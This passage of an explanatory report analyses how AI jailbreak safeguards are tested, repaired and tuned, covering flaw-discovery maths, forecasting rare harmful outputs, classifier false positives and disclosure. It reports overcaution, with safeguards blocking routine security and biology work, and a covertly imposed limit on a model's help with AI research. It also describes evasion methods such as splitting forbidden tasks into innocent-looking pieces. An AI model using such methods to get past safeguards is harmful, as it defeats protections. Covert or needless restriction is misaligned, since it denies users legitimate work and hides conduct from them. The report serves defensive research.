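to the rate of later discoveries. An easy flaw has a high λ but has almost certainly gone by time t. A very hard flaw is probably still there, but people rarely find it. The expression is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e × t). For N flaws, the rate of discovery after testing is therefore at most

N / (e × t).

With 50 flaws and 1,000 hours of testing, the limit is 50/2,718 per hour, or one discovery every 54 hours.

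A system reaches this limit if each of its flaws takes an average of 1,000 hours to find. With all 50 flaws present at the start of the test, testers would find one every 20 hours on average. By the end, the developer would have learned of about 32 and repaired them. It could then truthfully say it had fixed everything the testers found, but people would still find the other 18 at a rate of one every 54 hours. If the public spent another 1,000 hours searching in the first week, it would find about 12 of them. AISI's experts found new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after every round of repairs, which fits this pattern.

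Doubling the testing time only halves the limit. A developer whose safeguards have 50 flaws would therefore need about 18,400 hours of testing to guarantee an average of 1,000 hours between discoveries.

Most systems should do better than the limit because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the discovery rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the true rate will be about 4.2 times lower than the limit, or one discovery every 230 hours in the example. They also checked the limit against records of real failures. In an experiment with three versions of one program, which had 31 faults between them, most of the gaps between failures were longer than the limit predicted. One gap was far shorter because somebody had introduced a fault while repairing another.

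The model also assumes that the developer repairs each flaw the first time it causes a failure. If people must run into a flaw d times before the developer diagnoses it, the limit is d times higher. In the example, if each repair required two reports, discoveries could occur as often as every 27 hours.

The formula is harder to apply to an AI safeguard because nobody knows N. Software engineers can roughly estimate the number of faults from a program's length, but no similar method exists for a classifier. It also isn't clear what should count as one flaw when thousands of slightly different prompts get past it. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of a program with infinitely many, infinitely small faults, which no amount of testing and repair would improve. A safeguard would come close to this if each repair blocked only one wording, but it would behave more like a program with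 a few large faults if retraining blocked a whole family of attacks at once.

### An attacker needs only one flaw

The calculations so far give the chance that anyone finds a flaw, but a developer would prefer its own testers to find each flaw before an attacker does. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, argued that this is close to hopeless in any large system. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours to find. Paddy, an attacker, can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for them. Brian, who defends the system, has the source code, dozens of experts and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours a year.

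Anderson wrote that after a year Paddy would have found one bug and Brian 100,000, giving Brian a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. The figure for Paddy is right, but Anderson's assumptions give lower figures for Brian. Ten million hours is one hundredth of a billion, so Brian should find about 10,000 bugs, and his chance of having found Paddy's is about 1%. Anderson also says that Brian will have found it after ten years, but the probability by then is still only about 10%. Brian would need 300 years for a 95% chance.

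Correcting the arithmetic therefore strengthens the argument. If a system has N equally hard flaws, the defender needs about 3N times as many hours as the attacker to have a 95% chance of finding the attacker's flaw first. The defender has no realistic hope of this with a million flaws. With 50, the defender needs about 150 times the attacker's hours, which a large company might manage against a single amateur but not against a crowd.

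Anderson considered several things that might help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 helpers, which makes his task harder but not impossible. One repair might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) prevents a whole class of errors. Designers could also make the part of the system that enforces security small enough to check thoroughly. For an AI developer, retraining a classifier may similarly remove many flaws at once, and CaMeL, which enforces fixed rules on an assistant's actions, tries to keep the security-enforcing part small and checkable.

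Unlike Brian, the developer of a hosted model also has the advantage of seeing attempts to break it. Paddy could buy a copy of the product and test it at home for years without anyone knowing, but somebody attacking GPT-5.6 Sol has to send each attempt to OpenAI, which can learn from the failed attempts and close the account.

The argument also depends on the flaws being about equally hard to find. Anderson assumed that different testers find different bugs. If some flaws are much easier to find, attackers and defenders will tend to find the same ones first, and the defenders' fixes will help more than Anderson's figures suggest.

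### Do software flaws run out?

Ordinary software gives some evidence on whether finding and repairing flaws makes the next one harder to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a US government index of published security flaws, as it stood in May 2003, to count the flaws people reported over time in single versions of four operating systems, including 111 in Windows NT 4.0 and 106 in Solaris 2.5.1. None of the four showed a clear fall in the rate of discovery. When he instead grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

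Rescorla then combined all the data, knowing this would exaggerate how quickly flaws were running out. Even so, he found that half the flaws would remain undiscovered after roughly two and a half to three and a half years. Severe flaws ran out no faster than minor ones.

He showed only that his data could not rule out an undiminished supply of flaws. Some of his samples were small, and the index often omitted older versions that a flaw affected, so flaws could look newer than they were. He also had no measure of how hard people were looking. If twice as many people search a program after half its flaws are gone, the number of reports will stay about the same.

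Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers give security high priority. OpenBSD's public records include every change to the code, so they could trace each flaw to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been in the code from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of that period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline.

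The decline was slow, however. Half of the reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. Under a reliability-growth model, the estimated rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42, and an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws had been found, which would leave about 40. The developers' extensive security audit before the study began had missed all 87 of the reported flaws.

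These estimates depend on the choice of model and data. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models, and only one fitted well enough to use. Ozment had found a faster decline in an earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, but he later added a note that readers should rely on the slower estimate, which came from more data.

A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports the general result. They examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox web browser, and concluded that both became less vulnerable with age. Newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code. On average, flaws lasted less time in Firefox than in OpenBSD. The researchers suggest this may be because Firefox has more developers and publishes several trial versions before each release.

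All of these studies count discovered flaws, and that count depends on effort as well as on how many flaws exist. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people repairing flaws in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. A year with few repairs may therefore mean that fewer people were working on security. Similarly, a month without a reported jailbreak may mean that fewer people were looking for one.

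Old software becomes safer largely because the same code stays in use while people repair it. At least 61% of the code in the last version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter studied was unchanged after seven and a half years. Leading AI models do not last nearly that long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a newly trained model with new activation classifiers, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. Some flaws will have disappeared in the change and others will have carried over, but the public had no earlier chance to find the new ones.

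The lifetimes in years don't apply directly to AI, since many more people may attack a famous chatbot in a week than examined OpenBSD in a month. But the studies suggest that a few weeks of expert testing before launch would rarely find all the flaws in a large system, even if its developers took security seriously.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculations above treat every hour of effort as equal, but in practice attackers learn from their failures and share what they learn. If a published technique makes the search ten times faster, a flaw that took 3,333 hours to find now takes 333, and the public has a 95% chance of finding it within 1,000 hours instead of 10,000. Attacks that transfer from one model to another speed up the search from the day of release, because part of it is already done.

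The developer's testers who have privileged access should find more flaws in an hour than an outsider would. A thousand hours of their testing could be equivalent to many thousands of hours by the public, in which case comparing hours alone would make the test look weaker than it was.

Extra hours cannot make up for a lack of variety among the testers. Suppose one person in 500 has the knowledge to find a certain flaw, perhaps because it involves an unusual language or an obscure programming tool. A team of 20 people chosen at random has a 4% chance of including such a person, however long it works. The 339 participants in Anthropic's public demonstration would have had about an even chance. A crowd of 5,000 would almost certainly include one.

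Bishop and Bloomfield's model has a similar weakness, because it assumes that people use the system in the same way throughout. They explain that when use moves into a new area, the hours already spent elsewhere provide no protection, so the failure rate jumps and then falls as people find the flaws there. Plotted over time, the limit on the failure rate has a sawtooth shape. For example, a thousand hours of testing in English count as zero hours in any language where the safeguard behaves differently.

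The records of the Tropico-R telephone exchange system show this effect. Its makers tested it for nine months before putting it into service, and early in that period it looked unrealistically reliable, probably because the tests did not match real use. Even after long service, failures sometimes became more frequent. Bishop and Bloomfield link these increases to the installation of exchanges at new sites, where a different configuration or pattern of calls may have exposed faults that nobody had triggered before. Similarly, when a business connects an AI model to new software or gives it a new kind of task, the change may expose flaws that earlier use did not.

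Changes to the product also make earlier testing less useful. Only the hours after a flaw enters the system count towards finding it. A flaw introduced ten hours before the end of a 1,000-hour test could contribute up to 100 times as much to the later discovery rate as one present from the start. Late changes are common in AI safeguards, often because testing has revealed a problem, as it did with GPT-5.5.

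Testers of AI models often have only a short time and work on unfinished safeguards. AISI, for example, had two days with Fable 5 and spent part of that time adapting its methods. Reported testing time includes such work, although it does little to find flaws. After release, the public can study the finished product for as long as it likes.

Bishop and Bloomfield argue that many of these problems even out over the long term. The limit should hold again once people have used every part of a system for long enough and fixed the bad repairs. That is more reassuring for a telephone exchange that runs for decades than for the developer of a model that may stay at the front of the field for only a few months.

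### Forecasting failures from near misses

A developer can learn more from a limited test by measuring how close each failed attempt came to success. The rule of three treats all failed attempts alike, but a language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so it may refuse on the first try and give a harmful answer on the hundredth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used this variation to predict model failures that had not yet occurred.

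For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model's answer would show a particular harmful behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They then looked at how the highest probability grew as they tried more prompts. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, its logarithm roughly follows a power law:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k),

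where C and k are constants. They estimated the constants from the ten most successful prompts in a small test and used them to predict the results of a larger one.

Suppose the best prompt in 100 works 0.0045% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 0.67% of the time. The natural logarithm of the success rate has halved, from −10 to −5. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 should work about 8% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 29%. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

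To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They first measured the probability that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% did. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that did not focus on the most successful prompts.

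An exact sentence is an artificial target, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time. The keyword test is closer to what a developer wants to know, though an answer can contain the keyword and still be useless to someone trying to make the substance.

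Jones and colleagues also calculated the chance that at least one of many prompts succeeds when an attacker tries each once. If p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A model can be unsafe at scale even when no single prompt works reliably, because small chances of a harmful response add up across many prompts, just as they do when an attacker keeps repeating one attack.

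The forecasts depend on later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. The researchers assumed that attackers do not adjust their prompts in response to the model, which excludes the adaptive attacks that broke most of the published defences. They also forecast for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, whereas widely used models receive billions. They expect the method to work for larger numbers of prompts, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

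Red-teamers deliberately search for the worst prompt, but Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find a failure so rare that no user would ever meet it, or miss a common one by looking in the wrong place. Their forecasts can help plan the search. When they used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap attacking model or fewer from an expensive one, they chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a difference of more than a hundredfold.

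### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation used real conversations instead of prompts written for a test, and had Sol rewrite the last replies in past GPT-5.5 conversations. OpenAI predicted that Sol would break its content policies about as often as GPT-5.5 overall. It expected forbidden sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and unacceptable replies on mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only statistically significant changes, under a fairly lenient test that did not correct for the number of categories compared.

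The method's median error of 1.2 times comes from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, so it shows only that the simulation can reproduce behaviour that was already known. Testing the forecast for Sol would require comparing it with Sol's behaviour after release. OpenAI could not make a fair comparison like this for its earlier GPT-5.5 forecast because it had since changed the simulation too much, but it says it will prioritise such checks.

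The simulation provides little evidence about determined attackers, because it replays mostly ordinary conversations with an older model. It replaces only the final reply, so it can't show how a jailbreaker would have changed tactics when Sol refused. OpenAI also left out conversations that included images or other media.

Measuring rare misuse this way would also take a very large sample. By the rule of three, to show that some kind of serious misuse occurred in fewer than one conversation in a million, a developer would have to replay three million conversations without finding a case.

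Developers can also continue testing after release, which gives them more time to find flaws. OpenAI says it will run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 for as long as the model is in use. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live traffic and using the highest elicitation probability so far as a warning of how close the model is to a failure. Their forecasts would then be based on real requests, including ones no tester had thought of, and the developer could update them as use changed. But attackers also have access to the model by then, so the warning is useful only if the developer can act on it before attackers find the same weakness.

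## Repairs after release and what stricter blocking costs

A company that hosts its own model can change the safeguards at any time for all users at once. Makers of ordinary software often can't do this, because a repair protects only the customers who install it. The damage a jailbreak does therefore depends partly on how soon the developer learns of it, how long the repair takes, and whether the repair also stops the attacker's next attempt. It also depends on how many harmless requests the developer is willing to block, because a classifier that catches more attacks usually blocks more harmless requests too.

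### From a report to a retest

A repair begins when somebody reports a jailbreak or the developer's monitoring detects one. Staff first try to reproduce it, because the report may describe a one-off response. They then change the safeguards, often by retraining a classifier on examples of the attack or rewriting the policy it applies, and run the attack again to see whether it still works. OpenAI follows this sequence for GPT-5.6 and has a rapid response team to continue the work after release.

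Some repairs are quick. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could let an attacker control a user's session or impersonate the user. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI's attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, which an engineer can correct in the code. A classifier learns its behaviour from many examples, so an engineer can't fix it by editing a faulty line, and changing how it treats one kind of request can change how it treats others.

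In June 2026, Amazon's researchers got Anthropic's Fable 5 to reveal software flaws by asking it to repair code. By 30 June, less than three weeks later, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how many more. This increase was hard to avoid because a technician and an attacker can send the same repair request.

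The 99% figure also covers only the technique Amazon reported. In the "purple" experiment, retrained models resisted every familiar attack but failed as soon as researchers searched for new ones. A repair is much more useful if it also stops attacks nobody has reported yet.

### Whether a repair stops the next variant

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses a simple game between a defender and an attacker to show how much this matters. Suppose N attacks work against a system, and each round of testing tries one of the N at random. If each repair stops only the attack that prompted it, and k attacks still work, the average wait for the next discovery is

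N / k rounds.

With 1,000 attacks, testers find the first in one round, but they need an average of 1,000 rounds to find the last remaining attack and about 7,500 to find them all. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100, and one repair stops a whole family, testers need an average of only about 29 rounds to stop every attack. Real families differ in size and difficulty, and attackers can invent new ones, so developers should expect the work to take longer.

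*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer can stop a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example. The researchers used six known strategies, including ciphers and conversations that drift slowly towards a forbidden subject. For each strategy, they gave a language model one successful attack, and it wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained a classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests, and used it to screen the input to three models, including GPT-4o.

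The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used the same strategies and by 93.6% when they used altered versions it had not seen. Attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average when the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when they trained it with all the imitations. Blocking requests that matched certain patterns of text needed fewer resources and also worked well against the original strategies, but it did much worse against the altered ones.

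The repair only slightly increased refusals of harmless questions, which were drawn from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues caution that the classifier had probably not been trained on such conversations before, so some of its accuracy may have come from adapting to that collection.

The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker studied the repaired classifier and looked for a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a developer makes its repairs may be able to exploit the method. Their results are good evidence that a repair can block close variants of an attack, but little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who responds with something new.

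*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for requests unlike anything in its training data and learns from them. Existing classifiers stopped as few as 12% of the study's jailbreaks that were missing from their training data. AdaptiveGuard stopped all of them after a median of two updates. It still made mistakes on familiar kinds of request, scoring 85% after the updates on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

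*CAITLYN* (2026) comes closer to a real contest between attacker and defender, although it concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Its system writes new detection rules automatically, and the attacker was allowed to inspect them. Of 113 attacks that the rules had blocked, 50 were impossible to disguise because they had to contain text that the rules recognised. Rewriting got 38 of the others through. One further update stopped all 38, but it raised the share of harmless texts flagged from 0.4% to 2.0%. The paper calls this a slight increase, but it is fivefold, and repeated updates with similar increases would soon make a product unusable.

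Repairs to ordinary software can fail in the same way. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents attacked programs and other agents repaired them. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, though many of these rounds came from the same contests and so are not independent tests. In one round, testing showed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the repair and found a way past it. Someone attacking a hosted model has a harder task, because they cannot read the new classifier and learn only whether it blocks a request. Even so, running the original attack again is a weak test of a repair. A developer learns more by giving the repaired system back to the people who broke it, as OpenAI did with AISI.

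Developers can also repair a model by altering its internal activations. *PatchBench* (2026) collects confirmed failures, each consisting of a request and the harmful answer a model gave. Researchers can use them to test whether a repair removes the harmful answer and whether it damages the model's answers to similar requests.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will stop 99 attacks and miss one. It will also block about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in 100 of the requests it blocks are malicious. If r is the share of malicious requests it catches, f the share of harmless requests it flags and b the share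 of all requests that are malicious, then the malicious share of what it blocks is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When attacks are very rare, the share of blocked requests that are real attacks depends mostly on how the attack rate compares with the false-alarm rate. If one request in 100,000 is an attack and the filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless requests, false alarms outnumber real attacks by about 100 to one.

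The developer can make the classifier stricter or looser by changing its blocking threshold. The table compares the threshold in the example with two others, using invented but plausible rates.

| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Attacks missed, on average | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 0.01% | 5 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 10,000 |
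| Strict | 99.9% | 1% | 0.1 | 100,000 |

Moving from the loose setting to the middle one stops four more attacks and blocks 9,000 more harmless requests, or 2,250 per attack. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one blocks 100,000 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stops. If a wrongly blocked request costs a user one dollar in lost time, the strict setting is worth using only if the additional attacks it stops would each do more than $100,000 of damage on average. A biological weapon or a break-in at an international bank would easily exceed that, but most malicious requests would not.

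A second check on the blocked requests can greatly improve the trade-off. If it keeps blocking 99% of the malicious requests in the middle row and lets through 99% of the harmless ones, the system still stops 98 attacks and blocks only about 100 harmless requests. This is one reason both OpenAI and Anthropic use a classifier that needs little compute to flag suspicious traffic, then pass that traffic to a more careful one. The improvement will be smaller in practice, because the two classifiers are likely to make mistakes on the same requests.

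An average false positive rate of 0.1% can also hide large differences between users. If 1% of the 10 million requests concern computer security and nearly all the false positives occur among them, security professionals have about one request in ten wrongly blocked, while other users are almost unaffected.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. It reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes sessions where they correctly blocked something harmful, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to innocent users. It is also an average over all users, most of whom have no reason to ask about cyberattacks or viruses.

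However, Rob T. Lee, research chief at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO magazine that Fable 5 had handed his routine work to a weaker model, according to a report reposted on longform.social. The work included incident response, which means dealing with a break-in after it has happened. Anthropic later listed incident response among the harmless uses the classifiers should allow, so blocking it was a mistake by the company's own standard.

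Lee could at least tell that the system had switched models. Anthropic had also secretly limited how well Fable 5 could help with AI research, and it withdrew that policy within about a day of the launch (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits also make the classifier harder to improve, because developers need reports of false positives and users cannot report the ones they don't know about.

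At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. Safe and dangerous biology requests are hard to separate. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the organism that causes the disease, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

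Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that the new version reduced biology fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85% in its tests. The change mainly helped students, doctors and people with everyday medical questions. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers in those fields gained little.

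The cyber safeguards followed in September, with the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports the improvement as both 60% fewer false positives and about 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. These measures differ because an intervention can be correct. Part of the reduction came from a policy change: Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers had often blocked. A block that counted as correct in June might therefore count as a mistake in September, even if the classifier was no better at telling the two kinds of user apart.

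Customers had pressed for these changes. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs users' requests to different AI models said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A developer that blocks too much can lose customers to a rival with weaker safeguards, and those safeguards then matter more because more people use the rival's models.

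OpenAI also started with strict safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol. It says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. They may be catching more attacks, blocking more borderline work, or both, and OpenAI did not publish a false-positive rate that would separate the two. It expected the safeguards to block some harmless users, so it lets them easily resend a request to a less capable model. It plans to reduce the disruption as it learns from real use.

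### Whether looser safeguards protect less

A developer can reduce false positives without losing protection by making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Loosening the blocking threshold alone will let more attacks through. The published evidence on Fable 5.1 suggests that its cyber safeguards did not become much weaker, but this evidence is less conclusive than it first appears.

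Anthropic ran its automated attacker against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found them "comparably robust". The new classifiers flagged essentially all of a fixed set of harmful cyber requests. They also blocked far fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's classifiers, but still more than Opus 5's, because Anthropic kept a wider margin for the more capable model.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the discovery rate could still be as high as one every 25 hours, so the result is only weak evidence that such jailbreaks are rare. The testers also reported 11 possible breaks. In ten, they split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the purpose. Four of those ten produced a working exploit, and in all four a weaker model supplied the critical steps.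 Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve much the same unaided, but it does not report testing this.

The policy change makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in code and sometimes to write inputs that triggered them. Anthropic does not count this as a break, because its policy now allows the model to do both. In June, Amazon's researchers obtained similar results, which the government treated as grounds for export controls. Less than three months later, Anthropic was allowing a more capable model to give users much of the same help.

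Anthropic made the new rule because defenders usually have a program's source code and attackers often do not. Fable 5.1 therefore still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which is how companies usually sell software. The distinction makes sense for commercial products but is much less useful for open-source software, whose code attackers can read as easily as defenders can.

The evidence for the August change in biology is thinner. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally block harmful requests and dual-use research, but it published no figures on how well the classifier resists jailbreaks. A wider range of permitted subjects gives an attacker more ways to make a dangerous request look ordinary, even though answering elementary medical questions is not dangerous in itself. In Anthropic's later tests without the outside classifiers or a system prompt,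 the model behind Fable 5.1 handled long conversations about biological weapons somewhat worse than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that its usual instructions to the model and its other safeguards reduce this problem, so protection depends more heavily on them.

In the fairest test, the same people would attack the same model when it is protected by the old classifiers and when it is protected by the new ones, but no developer has published such a test for the 2026 changes.

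### Watching accounts and vetting users

Developers can tolerate more classifier mistakes if they have other ways to notice and stop an attacker. The rapid repairs that Peng and colleagues studied depend on the developer recognising a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if it could not do so in time to stop the answer. That usually requires keeping a record of the conversation.

Anthropic keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days for this reason. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the stated aims are to detect new attacks, new jailbreaks and misuse spread over many requests, and to reduce false positives. Customers such as banks and hospitals may not want an outside company to hold their data. Anthropic has developed an alternative in which the records stay on systems the customer controls and, by default, the customer's own staff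 do any human review. It planned to introduce this in stages from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention, which presumably makes slow attacks through those accounts harder to detect.

Records let a developer judge an account by its whole history instead of by one request. In the earlier example, about 99% of blocks are mistakes, so a single block is poor evidence of bad intent. Repeated blocks are better evidence for most people. If each of an ordinary user's requests has a 0.1% chance of being blocked by mistake, the chance of two or more mistaken blocks in 100 requests is only about 0.5%. But a security professional with a 10% chance each time would expect about ten. Suspending accounts after several blocks would therefore catch many of the defenders the developer most wants to keep. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" for this reason,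 and it may invite a flagged user to apply for trusted access instead of banning them.

Vetted access eases the problem by giving professionals a separate route, so the developer can treat repeated blocks among other users as more suspicious. It also means the model doesn't have to judge claims it cannot verify. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. However, vetting takes time and leaves people out. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, only a set of US organisations could use it.

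Bans also work poorly against attackers who can easily create new accounts. Anthropic says that companies copying the abilities of its models, a practice called distillation, often use thousands of fake accounts. Someone with that many accounts can spread requests across them so that no single account's history looks unusual.

### Reporting and rating jailbreaks

Developers cannot repair jailbreaks they don't know about. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a product from the other 82% may not know whether the company wants to hear about it.

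The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a 2025 post written with the National Cyber Security Centre, considers how far established methods for reporting software flaws could help with flaws in AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies suggested that bounties and disclosure programmes could help keep safeguards effective after release.

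AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that existing reporting channels have serious faults: many require overly broad confidentiality agreements, and developers grade the reports themselves under unpublished rules. The article proposes that developers first open public reporting channels and publish their grading rules. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, assess them and pass them to every company affected. Sharing reports this way could be especially useful because jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, and a report to one company leaves the others exposed. The clearinghouse would need very good security because it would hold a large collection of working attacks.

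Anthropic's draft severity scale is a step towards public grading rules. It adds up points on four measures to give a level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding points makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by a similar amount. For example, a jailbreak that works on ten times as many tasks and is ten times easier to obtain could plausibly do 100 times as much harm. The draft offers no evidence that a point on one measure raises the danger as much as a point on another.

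The total sets a minimum rating, which Anthropic's staff can raise, for instance when no repair is likely soon or when a jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The scale makes Anthropic's decisions easier to question, but they are not independent because Anthropic still does the grading.

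### Where repairs do not reach

No repair can take back an answer the model has already given. Peng and colleagues therefore think rapid repair suits dangers where each failure does little harm and an attacker must succeed many times. Many cyberattacks are like this, so the developer may notice the activity and close the hole partway through. Rapid repair is much less reassuring if one detailed answer about a biological weapon would be enough for an attacker, which is a good reason to accept more false positives in biology.

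Developers also leave some known weaknesses open to avoid disrupting customers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked a publicly documented distillation technique that involved editing earlier parts of a conversation. It applied the change only to new accounts on its programming interface, because some customers' software relied on making such edits. Existing accounts could keep making them until Anthropic released its next models.

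A repair to the newest model does not automatically protect older models that the developer still sells access to, because a classifier that reads activations works only with the model it was trained for. The developer has to repeat the work for each older model or withdraw it, and withdrawing it would disrupt the businesses that depend on it. Older models are usually less capable, so their jailbreaks tend to be less dangerous, but attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak among those capable enough to help them.

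Once a developer releases a model's weights, it loses all control over how the model is used. Two of the three models in Peng and colleagues' experiment, from Meta and Mistral, were open-weight, and the retrained classifier protected them because the researchers chose to run it. Anyone who downloads the same models can leave out the classifier and train away the models' own refusals. The developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall existing copies or see what people do with them. Distillation can extend this problem to hosted models, since whoever copies a model's abilities can release the result without adequate safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to decide before release whether the model's abilities would be acceptable with no safeguards.
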